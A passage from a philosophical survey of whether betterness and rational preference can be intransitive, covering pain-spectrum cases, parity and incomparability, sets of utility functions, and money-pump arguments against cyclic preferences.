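Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, makes a more limited claim, about preference instead of betterness. Fred is hungry and can have a slice of pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4, or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He likes spaghetti more than pizza and saltimbocca more than spaghetti. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, but an extra $4 does. Baumann represents his comparisons with these numbers:

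| Comparison | Advantage in taste | Advantage in money | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every sum is positive, so Fred's preferences form a cycle. His taste advantages add up, but his money advantages do not. Two taste advantages of 0.3 make 0.6, whereas two differences of $2 together count for 0.002 and one difference of $4 counts for 0.799. Tversky had already shown that such a combination can produce cycles. Baumann also claims that Fred need not be irrational.

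Baumann contrasts Fred with Kurt, who cares only about taste but prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Kurt's preferences are baffling, but two ordinary facts explain Fred's. Fred cares about more than one thing, and doubling a cost does not double how much it matters to him. Baumann thinks Fred deserves the benefit of the doubt. Fred could not do any better given what he cares about, and calling him irrational because his preferences are non-transitive assumes that rational preferences must be transitive, which is the point in dispute.

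One could object that Fred should work out how much he values each meal on its own before comparing them. Baumann replies that nobody can measure how desirable an option is by itself, because wanting something just means preferring it to the alternative. But this does not show that preferences may be cyclic. The utility function for finitely many outcomes also starts from pairwise comparisons, and it exists whenever those comparisons are complete and transitive. A more direct challenge to Fred is that paying an extra $2 twice means paying an extra $4, which Fred himself thinks matters.

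Baumann accepts that a good option is better than a neutral one and a neutral option is better than a bad one, and therefore that a rational cycle must consist entirely of good options or entirely of bad ones. Rachels's pains are all bad, and Parfit's populations all have lives worth living, so both cases satisfy this restriction. The self-torturer's cycle appears to violate it. If setting 0 is neutral, then setting 1 is good and setting 1,000 is bad. Somewhere after setting 1 there must be a first bad setting, and he prefers it to the setting before it, which is not bad.

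### How to choose from a cycle

If betterness can be cyclic, we may not be able to use it to decide what to choose. Temkin describes someone choosing among seven cars by comparing two, discarding the worse one, and comparing the better one with the next car, until only one remains. This method takes six comparisons and is reliable only if betterness is transitive. If Fred chose his lunch this way, he would end up with whichever meal he considered last.

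Handfield objects to cyclic betterness in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. He describes twelve unpleasant experiences, from a month of excruciating torture to many years with a mosquito bite. If they form a cycle, each is worse than some other, so the rule of choosing an outcome that is no worse than any other can't guide the choice. If every choice is then equally rational, choosing the torture is as rational as choosing the mosquito bite, which Handfield finds absurd.

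Baumann accepts that a theory of rationality gives no guidance on which option to take from a cycle, and says that the person should just pick one. This advice is harmless for Fred's lunch, but it does not answer Handfield's objection in the torture case.

Rachels's better answer is that a rational person will not always prefer what is better when all the options in a cycle are available. She may keep X and refuse to swap it for Z, even though she knows Z is better. She can also act on reasons other than overall betterness, such as a special reason to avoid an outcome with far greater pain than another available outcome. That reason would rule out the year of agony, and presumably B, C and D as well, so she would end up near the mild end of the chain, even though each outcome there is worse than the one before it. Rachels adds that exceptions to transitivity are rare, so it can remain a rule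 of thumb.

Handfield suggests that Temkin's examples may not require a cycle. In the mere addition case, each of Temkin's judgements concerns a choice between two outcomes, and as far as Handfield knows, Temkin does not say how any two of them compare when all three are available. Betterness could therefore be transitive within every fixed set of options, which would always leave at least one option no worse than the others. The drawback is that adding an option could reverse a ranking. A might be better than B when they are the only two options, but worse once A-plus is available. Handfield thinks this would disrupt practical reasoning much less than a cycle within a single set of options, but if he had to give something up, he would rather give up the assumption that all outcomes are comparable.

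## The view that betterness must be transitive

Almost every philosopher who discusses the transitivity of "better than" accepts it, as Muñoz notes in *Sources of transitivity* (2022), and many think it too obvious to deny. But the judgements in the pain spectrum also seem obvious to many people. A defender of transitivity therefore needs to give a reason for keeping it and say which judgement about pain is wrong.

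### The meaning of "better than"

If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal. Anyone who denied this would seem not to understand the word "taller". Broome thinks the same holds for "better". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) describes Broome as claiming that transitivity is a logical truth about comparatives.

The philosopher Michael Huemer reaches the same conclusion from two premises. The first is that "x is better than y" means that x has more goodness than y. The second is that how much goodness a thing has does not depend on what we compare it with. So if A has more goodness than B, and B has more than C, then A has more than C.

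On Temkin's Essentially Comparative View, how good an outcome is can depend on what it is compared with. Huemer accepts that someone could have a concept that works this way, but says it isn't the concept of goodness. This reply settles little, because Temkin is asking which outcome we have most reason to prefer, whether or not we call that outcome "better".

Muñoz finds another gap in the argument. He separates three assumptions:

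1. One outcome is better than another exactly when its value is higher.
2. An outcome's value is the same whatever we compare it with.
3. We can rank values like numbers on a line.

Together these imply transitivity, but the first two alone do not. Muñoz recalls Temkin's example of three dice. Die A has the faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, die B has 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, and die C has 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3. Ignoring ties, A beats B with odds of 6 to 5, B beats C with odds of 14 to 13, and C beats A with odds of 6 to 5. So "is more likely to win against" is not transitive, even though each die's faces stay the same.

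Values could work similarly. Muñoz imagines 100 populations, each ten times the size of the one before, with average welfare falling from 100 to 1 in steps of 1. He gives each population a fixed value with two parts, its average welfare and its total welfare. If two averages differ by less than 99, the population with the higher total is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher average is better. Each population is then better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last.

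This rule is crude and its cut-off is arbitrary, but it shows that someone can believe in fixed values and still accept cycles. When Huemer writes of a "degree of goodness", he assumes that goodness comes in amounts on a single scale, which a believer in cycles could deny. Muñoz leaves open whether any rule that produces cycles is plausible enough to accept.

Handfield suggests that betterness is transitive within each set of options, without assuming that values are fixed. Temkin thinks we also need to combine judgements made about different sets. Otherwise, someone who knows from one choice that apples are better than bananas, and bananas better than carrots, can't infer that apples are better than carrots when the options change. Handfield thinks we can do without that inference, but an agent might then need a different utility function for each set of options.

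### Cycles that mix good and bad outcomes

Baumann held that a rational cycle must consist entirely of good options or entirely of bad ones. Nebel argues that the reasoning behind the pain spectrum breaks this restriction. He describes 26 possible lives that combine pleasure and pain:

| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million years, mild | 1 year, agony |
| B | 50 million years, slightly stronger | 2 years, slightly milder |
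| … | … | … |
| Y | 6 years, almost ecstasy | 17 million years, mild |
| Z | 3 years, ecstasy | 34 million years, milder still |

Each step halves the duration of the pleasure, doubles the duration of the pain, and changes their intensity only slightly, so each life seems worse than the one before. But Z seems better than A to anyone who prefers a few years of ecstasy to any amount of mild pleasure, and prefers any amount of mild pain to a year of agony. These judgements form a cycle, in which A seems bad and Z seems good.

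Nebel then adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. If A is bad, then B is bad because it is worse than A, C is bad because it is worse than B, and so on to Z. Similarly, anything better than something good is also good, so if Z is good, then so are Y, X and the rest back to A. Someone who accepts the cycle must therefore say that all 26 lives are good, that all are bad, or that none is good or bad. Nebel never assumes transitivity, so his argument doesn't beg the question against people who believe in cycles.

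Temkin's example of a series of heads seems to count against such principles. Each head has many more hairs than the last, but they are spread slightly less evenly. Each head seems hairier than the one before, but the final head has a bald spot six inches across and seems bald. So a head might not be hairy even though it is hairier than a hairy head. Nebel replies that if the number of hairs can make one head hairier than another, it should also help determine whether a head is hairy.

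Nebel also appeals to what we want. If the principle about goodness is false, someone could be right to want x and to prefer y to x, but have no reason to want y. Nebel doubts that anyone could even have this combination of attitudes. He admits that his arguments aren't decisive, but he finds the principles more plausible than the judgements that produce the cycle.

A believer in cycles could instead say that nothing is good or bad, only better or worse than something else. Nebel finds this absurd, since a year of agony is bad if anything is. He also considers whether our standard of comparison shifts as we move along the spectrum, so that the judgements only seem to conflict. But someone deciding which of the 26 lives to create could judge them all from one neutral standpoint, and each would still seem worse than the one before. This is also a problem for Handfield's defence, because the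 judgements still conflict when all 26 options are available at once.

### The dominance argument

Huemer argues that cyclic betterness leads to a contradiction. His example involves 100 pains. Pain 1 is a year of horrific torture, and each later pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long, until pain 100 is barely noticeable discomfort for 2^99 years. A believer in cycles thinks that each pain is worse than the one before, and that pain 1 is worse than pain 100. Huemer then compares suffering all the odd-numbered pains with suffering all the even-numbered ones.

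- Match pain 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on up to 99 with 100. The even-numbered pain is worse in every pair, so the even-numbered collection is worse.
- Match pain 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on up to 98 with 99, and then match 100 with 1. The odd-numbered pain is worse in every pair, so the odd-numbered collection is worse.

Two collections cannot each be worse than the other. If pain 1 is not worse than pain 100, the second matching no longer works and the contradiction disappears. Huemer concludes that we should give up the judgement that pain 1 is worse than pain 100.

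Huemer's argument assumes that if every pain in one collection is worse than its match in another, the first collection is worse. But how bad a pain is may depend on what else the person suffers. In another of Temkin's cases, we face 1,000 choices about the same 1,010 people. Each time, we can give 1,000 days of pain to one of them, a different person each time, or one day of pain to all of them. Spreading the pain seems better in each choice. But if we spread it every time, all 1,010 people suffer for 1,000 days, whereas concentrating it every time would have spared ten of them. Anyone who accepts all 1,000 judgements has already rejected Huemer's assumption.

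We could stop the pains from interacting by giving them to 50 people, one pain each. But the two matchings then distribute the even-numbered pains differently. Whoever would have had pain 1 gets pain 2 in the first matching and pain 100 in the second. Someone who rejects transitivity could say that the odd-numbered pains are better than the first distribution and worse than the second, even though the two distributions are equally bad. So believers in cycles can answer the dominance argument without contradiction, but they have to reject another plausible principle.

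### Two ways to score the pains

A defender of transitivity still has to say which judgement in the spectrum is false. Suppose the first pain has intensity 100 and lasts two years, and each step cuts the intensity by 10% and doubles the duration. The table shows scores for some of these pains under two formulas, where a higher score means a worse pain.

| Pain | Intensity | Years | Intensity × years | Intensity × (1 − 2^(−years)) |
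|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 75 |
| 2 | 90 | 4 | 360 | 84.4 |
| 3 | 81 | 8 | 648 | 80.7 |
| 4 | 72.9 | 16 | 1,166 | 72.9 |
| 23 | 9.8 | 8.4 million | 83 million | 9.8 |

If badness is intensity times duration, the score rises by 80% at every step. This fits with how each step seems to make things worse, but it also implies that mild discomfort is worse than agony if it lasts long enough. Even 21 years at an intensity of 10 would score 210, more than the first pain.

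On the other formula, extra years count for less and less, and a pain's score always stays below its intensity. The mild pain at the end is then much better than the first pain, as most people think. But moving from the second pain to the third no longer makes things worse. A pain at an intensity of 81 always scores below 81, so four years at an intensity of 90 are worse than a billion years at 81.

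No other formula can keep both judgements, because if the scores get worse at every step, the last score is worse than the first. To turn these comparisons into a utility function, we must either accept that enough mild discomfort is worse than agony or deny that every step makes things worse.

### Accepting that mild discomfort can be worse

Huemer accepts that enough mild discomfort is worse than torture. He thinks people judge outcomes partly by how much attraction or aversion they feel when imagining them, and that these feelings don't grow in proportion when the quantities are large. Even if a billion years of pain is a thousand times worse than a million years, nobody feels a thousand times the aversion. People therefore underestimate how bad very long periods of mild pain are.

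Huemer thinks people also underestimate the value of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, because a billion lives don't feel a thousand times more valuable than a million. He therefore accepts Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion.

One could avoid that conclusion by limiting how much value welfare can add, as the second formula does for pain. Huemer objects that the value of having a child would then depend on how many people have already lived and how well off they were. Research on ancient Egypt could therefore bear on whether to have children. With a limit, one outcome can also be worse than another even though it is better for almost everyone. Suppose everyone in one huge population has the same low level of welfare, while in another of the same size nobody has less and most people have more, in unequal amounts. If the value of welfare in both populations is close to the limit,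 the extra welfare adds almost nothing, and equality can make the first population better overall.

Huemer's explanation gives a reason to distrust judgements about enormous numbers. This applies both to the comparison between torture and mild discomfort and to the later steps in his own spectrum, which also involve durations that nobody can imagine. Rachels's headaches all fit into one day, so an inability to imagine long durations can't explain why people prefer the mildest one to the worst.

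### Rejecting one of the steps

The second formula illustrates the Zeno objection that Voorhoeve and Binmore raise in *Defending transitivity against zeno's paradox*. Two years of pain at intensity 100 score 75, four years at 90 score 84.4, eight years at 85 score 84.7, and sixteen years at 84.8 score almost 84.8. We can always find a slightly milder and longer pain that is worse. But the reductions in intensity must keep shrinking, and the intensity can never fall below 84.6, so the chain never reaches mild discomfort.

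Carlson's reply, that steps of a fixed size are just as plausible, depends on an ambiguity in Rachels and Temkin's claim. They might mean that, for every pain, there is some small reduction in intensity that a long enough duration would outweigh, or, more strongly, that the same small reduction would be outweighed for every pain. The second formula satisfies only the weaker claim, so defending transitivity in Voorhoeve and Binmore's way means giving up the stronger one.

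Theron Pummer, another philosopher, describes two possible consequences of this. One is that extra duration eventually stops mattering much. On the second formula, for example, extending a pain of intensity 90 from 10 years to 1,000 years adds less than 0.09 to its badness, less than the badness of a single year at intensity 0.2. The other is that a slight difference in intensity can outweigh any difference in duration. Pummer calls both kinds of view "hypersensitive" to intensity and finds them implausible.

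But he argues that rejecting transitivity doesn't avoid the problem. His argument compares every pain with the same two years of torture:

1. Three years of torture are worse than two.
2. If some number of years at one intensity is worse than two years of torture, then some much larger number of years at a slightly lower intensity is also worse than two years of torture.
3. Repeating step 2 shows that enough years of pain as mild as a hangnail are worse than two years of torture.

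This argument doesn't use transitivity, since none of its inferences rests on a comparison between neighbouring pains. Anyone who rejects its conclusion, as Temkin would like to, has to reject step 2 at some point in the spectrum. There must then be two almost identical intensities of pain such that enough years at the higher one would be worse than two years of torture, but no number of years at the lower one would be.

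Temkin could answer that a long duration can outweigh a small difference in intensity but not a large one. But this doesn't explain why the boundary falls between one pair of almost identical intensities instead of another. Since people on both sides must accept something like this boundary, avoiding it is not a good reason to give up transitivity. Pummer concludes that the spectrum gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity, but he does not say which judgement about the pains is false.

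Nebel tentatively rejects the claim that every step makes things worse. He compares the spectrum with judgements about health. A slight rise in blood sugar doesn't seem enough to make a healthy person unhealthy, especially if her blood pressure improves a lot. But many such trade-offs can leave her with dangerously high blood sugar, and then she is not healthy, however good her other results are. On one theory of vagueness, she stops being healthy at an exact point, although nobody can know where it is. Nebel suggests that the spectrum may have a similar point.

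Rachels replies that removing one hair makes no difference, whereas every step in the pain spectrum does. Nebel's comparison weakens this reply, because each change in the health example also makes a difference, yet the series still leads to a false conclusion. Nebel remains open to Huemer's alternative, though he finds it hard to accept.

### Similarity-based choice

If one of the steps doesn't make things worse, a defender of transitivity should explain why they all seem to. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, suggest that people use a procedure with three stages:

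1. If one option is better on both features, choose it.
2. If the options are similar on one feature but not on the other, ignore the similar feature and choose by the other.
3. If neither stage settles the choice, use some other criterion.

Two neighbouring pains have similar intensities but very different durations, so people ignore intensity and judge the longer pain worse. The first and last pains are not similar in either respect, so people use another criterion. The small reductions in intensity that they ignored between neighbours add up to a large difference, which leads them to judge the agony worse.

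Voorhoeve and Binmore apply the same idea to the self-torturer, whom they call Alice. Neighbouring settings can't all feel the same, so if Alice recorded how she felt many times at each setting, she might report slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11. Turning the dial from 10 to 11 would then give her $10,000 and a slightly higher chance of discomfort. She may treat 18% and 19% as similar and consider only the money. If she does this at every step, the differences she ignores add up to excruciating pain by setting 1,000.

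Some defenders of transitivity accept, as Tversky did, that comparing options feature by feature makes choices easier. But they think rational people would revise their preferences on seeing that this procedure had made them intransitive. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* cites research on how people judge episodes of pain, and concludes that the preferences in Rachels's and Temkin's example may result from bias.

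This explanation mainly casts doubt on the judgements about neighbouring pains, whereas Huemer's casts doubt on the comparison between the first and the last. Since the two explanations favour giving up different judgements, a psychological explanation of a judgement cannot settle which judgement is false. Careful people also do not always revise their preferences once they see the cycle. Temkin has known about it for decades and still finds all the judgements hard to give up.

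### Choosing from the whole spectrum

Horta's *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View* (2014) argues that abandoning transitivity wouldn't solve the puzzle. The spectrum compares outcomes in pairs, but someone free to choose any of them would want to know which is best overall. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues that this question has several possible answers, none of which depends on whether betterness is transitive.

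In the numerical example with 23 pains, someone who multiplies intensity by duration would choose the first pain, because it has the lowest score, while someone who uses the other formula would choose the last. Rachels, who accepts cycles, would also choose from near the mild end, because he allows a special reason to avoid much greater pain. He still has to decide whether avoiding agony matters more than avoiding a very long period of mild pain, and people who use the two formulas differ on the same question.

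Horta thinks the examples show that our intuitions about pairs of outcomes are inconsistent, but he does not single out one to reject. He thinks many people are more confident in consistency and transitivity than in any of those intuitions, and he concludes that the intuitions may not track moral facts that exist independently of us. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin denies that his views about transitivity support this conclusion.

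If intuitions about pain are so unreliable, one might also doubt the intuition that betterness is transitive. Huemer thinks the transitivity intuition is more trustworthy because it comes from thinking about how value works in general, not from an emotional reaction to a particular case. But the claim that a much longer pain is worse than a slightly more intense one is also about how value works in general, and most people can find it plausible without imagining any particular pain.

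## The view that some outcomes have no exact ranking

The two formulas for scoring pains assume that, for any two pains, either one is worse or they are exactly equally bad. Some philosophers deny this, so they can accept transitivity and still hold that agony is worse than mild discomfort, without saying that any step in the pain spectrum makes things better.

### The small-improvement argument

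*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Suppose someone knows all about both and thinks neither would be better for her. We can test whether they are equally good by adding a small pay rise to one of them.

1. Accounting is not better than skydiving, and skydiving is not better than accounting.
2. Accounting with a slightly higher salary is better than accounting.
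3. Accounting with a slightly higher salary is still not better than skydiving.
4. If accounting and skydiving were equally good, anything better than accounting would also be better than skydiving.
5. So accounting and skydiving are not equally good.

Neither career is then better than the other, and they are not equally good, so there is a gap between them. If the argument is about her preferences instead, she has a preferential gap.

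Step 4 assumes a form of transitivity. Someone who is sure that any two outcomes have an exact ranking could accept the first three steps and give up transitivity instead. The argument therefore doesn't independently support transitivity, but it gives people who already accept transitivity a reason to give up completeness.

In a complete ranking, "not worse than" means the same as "at least as good as". When the ranking has gaps, one outcome can be not worse than another without being at least as good. For example, accounting is not worse than skydiving, and skydiving is not worse than better-paid accounting, but accounting is worse than better-paid accounting. So "not worse than" is not transitive here, although "better than" still is.

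This view resolves part of the mere addition paradox. If A and A-plus have no exact ranking, B can be better than A-plus without being better than A, so the argument no longer leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. But A can't be better than B, because it would then also be better than A-plus. Anyone who thinks B is worse than A still has to give up one of the other judgements.

### Incomparability, vagueness and parity

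Philosophers disagree about what such a gap is. Some think there isn't one, because either one career is better or the two are exactly equal, and we can't tell which. Others think the careers are incomparable, so that even someone who knew everything could not rank them. On a third view, "better than" is vague, and the careers are a borderline case, as some men are borderline bald.

Chang defends a fourth possibility, that the careers are "on a par". She thinks philosophers too readily assume that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would wrongly call two equally good things incomparable. Chang thinks people who overlook parity make a similar mistake.

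Chang uses a chain of small changes to argue that pairs such as Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than some very bad painter. If we improve the painter slightly, one respect at a time, we can eventually reach someone like Michelangelo. Chang assumes that such a small change can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. *Parity and comparability* objects that this assumption may beg the question against people who believe in incomparability. Her argument also resembles the step-by-step reasoning that causes trouble in the pain spectrum, and Chang accepts that her arguments look like sorites arguments.

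The small-improvement argument does not rule out vagueness either, as *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out. Chang agrees, but gives a separate reason for thinking that these cases are not just vague. If we arbitrarily call a borderline man bald, there is nothing further to find out, whereas arbitrarily calling accounting "better" leaves open how the careers really compare. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness can still explain most of what is puzzling about such cases.

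### Handfield's two gaps

In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield imagines a man choosing among the twelve experiences that run from torture to a mosquito bite. At most steps he prefers the shorter, more intense experience to the next one, but he also prefers the mosquito bite to the torture. He can't decide between a long migraine and a shorter but nastier bout of flu, so he keeps whichever he starts with, even when offered a small payment to swap. He does the same at one other step.

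This view requires at least two gaps in the ranking. If the only gap were between flu and migraine, the other steps would still rank torture above flu and migraine above the mosquito bite. Since the mosquito bite is better than torture, migraine would be better than flu by transitivity, and there would be no gap between them.

A second gap, say between mild torture and food poisoning with a sprained ankle, removes the contradiction. The twelve experiences then form two chains, listed here from best to worst:

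- Migraine, sprained ankle, bee sting, mosquito bite, then the four kinds of torture from excruciating to mild.
- Food poisoning with a sprained ankle, food poisoning with a bee sting, food poisoning, flu.

If he can choose freely, he will take the experience at the top of either chain, because nothing is better than either. He has no reason to choose torture, as Handfield worried he might if betterness were cyclic. But there must now be a gap between every experience in one chain and every experience in the other. If flu were better than excruciating torture, for example, food poisoning with a sprained ankle would be better than mild torture, and the second gap would close. To rank flu above torture, he would have to move the gaps or add more.

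The man's habit of keeping what he has follows a rule that the economist Michael Mandler calls status quo maintenance, which is to swap only for something strictly better. Without this rule, someone might swap better-paid accounting for skydiving, and then skydiving for accounting at the original, lower salary. Mandler shows that, in a broad class of choices, the rule protects people whose rankings have gaps from such losses. Psychologists and economists often explain the habit by saying that people value things more once they own them. Mandler's explanation doesn't require their preferences to change.

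### Vague boundaries between pains

Handfield denies that the more intense pain is better at every step, because he thinks that at two or more steps neither pain is better. Mozaffar Qizilbash and Christopher Knapp say instead that some of these comparisons are indeterminate. As Handfield explains their view, a slightly milder but much longer pain is worse if both pains are awful or if neither is. The comparison can change when one pain is awful and the other isn't. But "awful" is vague, so for borderline pains in the middle of the spectrum, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the longer one is worse. Handfield doubts that this follows, since two pains could both be borderline awful even though one is definitely worse.

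Rachels and Temkin deny that the spectrum is a puzzle about vagueness. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, constructs a similar chain that clearly is a puzzle about vagueness. He says that one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. The chain starts with an ecstatic pleasure, and each later pleasure lasts twice as long as the one before but is slightly less intense. Each seems to outdo the one before, because its total intensity is greater and the drop seems too small to end the ecstasy. But the last pleasure is barely noticeable, so it does not outdo the first.

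"Outdoes" is transitive by definition, so at least one step must fail. Thomas explains this using supervaluationism, the theory that a vague claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Suppose one acceptable way counts the first 100 levels of intensity as ecstatic, and another counts the first 101. The step from level 100 to level 101 fails on the first way, and the step from level 101 to level 102 fails on the second. So it is true that some step fails, but not true of any particular step that it fails.

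Every step in Thomas's chain changes both intensity and duration, so Rachels can't show that vagueness is irrelevant by contrasting such steps with removing a single hair. Thomas leaves open whether vagueness is the best explanation of every spectrum.

### "Almost better"

Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, allow gaps in a ranking to come in degrees. People can reasonably weigh quality against quantity in different ways, and each way gives a complete and transitive ranking. One outcome is better than another if it is higher in all these rankings, and "almost better" if it is higher in nearly all of them.

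One example compares four populations that spend their lives listening to music. Some people listen to Bach, more listen to Strauss, even more to the saxophonist Kenny G, and a huge number to the local army band. Every ranking includes a point at which music becomes muzak, and the rankings differ only in where that point is. No number of extra listeners can make up for crossing it, but otherwise a large enough increase in listeners outweighs a small loss in quality.

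| Place | Muzak starts with the army band | Muzak starts with Kenny G | Muzak starts with Strauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| 2nd | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| 3rd | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| 4th | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three rankings put Strauss above Bach, two put Kenny G above Strauss, and two put the army band above Kenny G. If agreement among two-thirds of the rankings is enough for "almost better", each population is almost better than the one before it. Yet all three rankings put Bach above the army band, so the Bach population is simply better. "Almost better" can also form a cycle, since Strauss is almost better than Bach, Kenny G than Strauss, and Bach than Kenny G. This cycle is Condorcet's voting paradox, with rankings in place of voters.

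A stricter standard for "almost better" does not prevent this. Hájek and Rabinowicz construct n − 1 rankings of n populations, all of which place the first population above the last. Yet for each population after the first, all but one of the rankings place it above the previous one. With 26 populations, that is 24 of the 25 rankings, or 96%.

On this view, some of the apparent improvements are only almost improvements, while the others can be real. Likewise, some pains in the pain spectrum are only almost worse than the ones before. But sharp boundaries remain. Any complete and transitive ranking that puts the last population below the first must put at least one population below the one before it. If that population ranks lower however large it is, no increase in numbers can make up for the small loss of quality. Pummer found a similar boundary implausible. Hájek and Rabinowicz keep one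 in every ranking, but they don't have to say that any one location is correct.

### A set of utility functions

A single utility function can't represent gaps, but a set of utility functions can. The agent prefers A to B if every function in the set gives A the higher number, and she is indifferent if every function gives them equal numbers. If the functions rank A and B differently, she has a gap.

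Suppose one function gives more weight to security and assigns 6 to accounting, 7 to better-paid accounting and 4 to skydiving. Another gives more weight to excitement and assigns them 3, 4 and 8. Better-paid accounting scores higher than accounting on both functions, so she prefers it. Skydiving scores below both versions of accounting on the first function and above both on the second, so she has a gap in both comparisons, as the small-improvement argument requires.

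Two functions are also enough for a short pain spectrum. In the next table, each pain is milder than the one above it but lasts much longer. Under u₁, only torture counts as awful, while under u₂ everything except the mosquito bite does. Both functions rank awful pains below the others and, within each group, rank longer pains below shorter ones.

| Pain | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | 1 | 3 |
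| Food poisoning | 4 | 2 |
| Migraine | 3 | 1 |
| Mosquito bite | 2 | 4 |

Both functions rank food poisoning above migraine, and the mosquito bite above torture. They disagree about how to rank torture against food poisoning, and migraine against the mosquito bite. The chain therefore has exactly two gaps, the minimum that Handfield needs.

If every utility function in a set gives A a higher number than B, and B a higher number than C, then every function gives A a higher number than C. The strict preferences that a set represents are therefore always transitive, and no set can represent a cycle. But if there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's strict preferences are transitive and contain no cycle, some set of utility functions represents them. The set can consist of one function for each complete ranking without ties that agrees with all her strict preferences. When she prefers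 neither of two outcomes, some of these rankings put one first and some put the other first. Outcomes between which she is indifferent must be treated as a single outcome.

Utility functions alone don't show what kind of gap a person's ranking has. They could represent different permissible preferences or different ways of making "better" precise. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) shows that one formal model can include both vagueness and incommensurability. Chang thinks partial rankings leave out some attitudes a rational person can have, because they don't distinguish parity from incomparability.

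A set of utility functions also doesn't always determine what the agent should choose. According to *Marginal utility matters*, agents without a preference may keep the status quo unless all their conflicting attitudes favour a change, or choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Handfield's man follows the first rule.

### The objection that every step seems clear

The main objection is that the steps in the spectrum don't feel like gaps in the ranking. People hesitate between accounting and skydiving, but they feel sure that a much longer and only slightly milder pain is worse, and smaller steps make them surer.

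Handfield replies that a person can be confident about each step without being confident that all of them are right. Believing that they are all right takes many judgements, whereas believing that torture is worse than the mosquito bite takes only one. He can't say where the gaps are, but Temkin can't say which three pains violate transitivity either. Handfield's point about confidence has limited force, because the same reason supports every step. Someone who finds that reason convincing may be almost as sure of all the steps together as of any one of them.

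Hájek and Rabinowicz have a better explanation of why the steps seem clear. If 96% of reasonable rankings favour the new population, people can easily overlook the rest and mistake "almost better" for "better". If there were ordinary gaps, people should be undecided or make mistakes in both directions, but nearly all of them judge that each new population is better. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that people who think carefully about a step may notice a slight hesitation, though they don't test this experimentally.

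Large changes are harder for this view to explain. A small pay rise doesn't settle the choice between accounting and skydiving, but a large enough one presumably would. In the usual version of the pain spectrum, torture is worse than mild discomfort of any length. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, argue that blocking this version requires "radical" incommensurability or indeterminacy, meaning that at some steps, even making the milder pain last a billion times longer would not make it definitely worse than the more intense one. They consider this a significant drawback. Handfield's own example avoids it because he claims only that a month of torture is worse than a fixed number of years with a mosquito bite.

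## Whether cyclic preferences harm the agent who has them

Even if an agent rechecks every judgement in a cycle and stands by them all, the cycle may still harm her. Defenders of the money-pump argument say it does, because she will pay for something she could have kept for free.

### The standard pump

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The professor's three contracts come from this example. A is the full professorship at $5,000, B is one rank lower with $500 more, and C is one rank lower again with another $500. Levy (2014) quotes the original story at length in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*. In it, a Mr S. pays his head of department $25 to move from C to B and another $25 to move from B to A. The head then remarks that Mr S. would rather have C, and offers to arrange that too. Gustafsson suggests in *Money-Pump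 Arguments* that the three may only have meant that Mr S. would regret whatever he chose.

One payment is enough for the argument. Suppose the professor takes the higher salary if the gap exceeds $600, and otherwise takes the higher rank. He then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Let A− be the full professorship at $4,980. He prefers A to A−, since the rank is the same and the pay is better. But he prefers A− to B, because the gap of $520 is too small to outweigh rank. He starts with A, and the dean makes three offers:

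1. Swap A for C.
2. Swap C for B.
3. Swap B for A−.

If he considers each offer by itself, he accepts all three. He ends up earning $4,980 in a post he already had at $5,000.

This shows little if the offers take him by surprise, because anyone can lose to someone who knows more. If he knows all three offers in advance, he can use backward induction, predicting his last choice first and working back. He would accept the third offer, since he prefers A− to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A−, so he would refuse it and keep C, which he prefers. That makes the first offer a choice between C and A, so he accepts it and stops at C, having paid nothing.

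### A pump that catches an agent with foresight

*Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) describes a pump that backward induction does not stop. The dean still makes three offers, but he repeats any offer the professor refuses. The professor would accept the last offer whatever it was, because every trade gives him something he prefers. He would end up with A− if he had traded twice before, B if he had traded once, and C if he had not traded at all. Working back, he would also accept the second offer, whether or not he had accepted the first. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A−, and refusing it leads to B. He prefers A− to B, so he makes all three trades.

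But this reasoning relies on predictions about what the agent would do after refusing an offer he should have accepted. Someone who has just chosen irrationally might well doubt that he will choose rationally next time, and then he can't work out what refusing would lead to.

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the problem by asking for the payment first. In their Upfront Money Pump, the professor again starts with A, and the offers end as soon as he accepts one.

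| Offer | Accepting gives him | Refusing leads to | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to keep A | A− | B | Accept |
| 2. Swap A for B | B | C | Accept |
| 3. Swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

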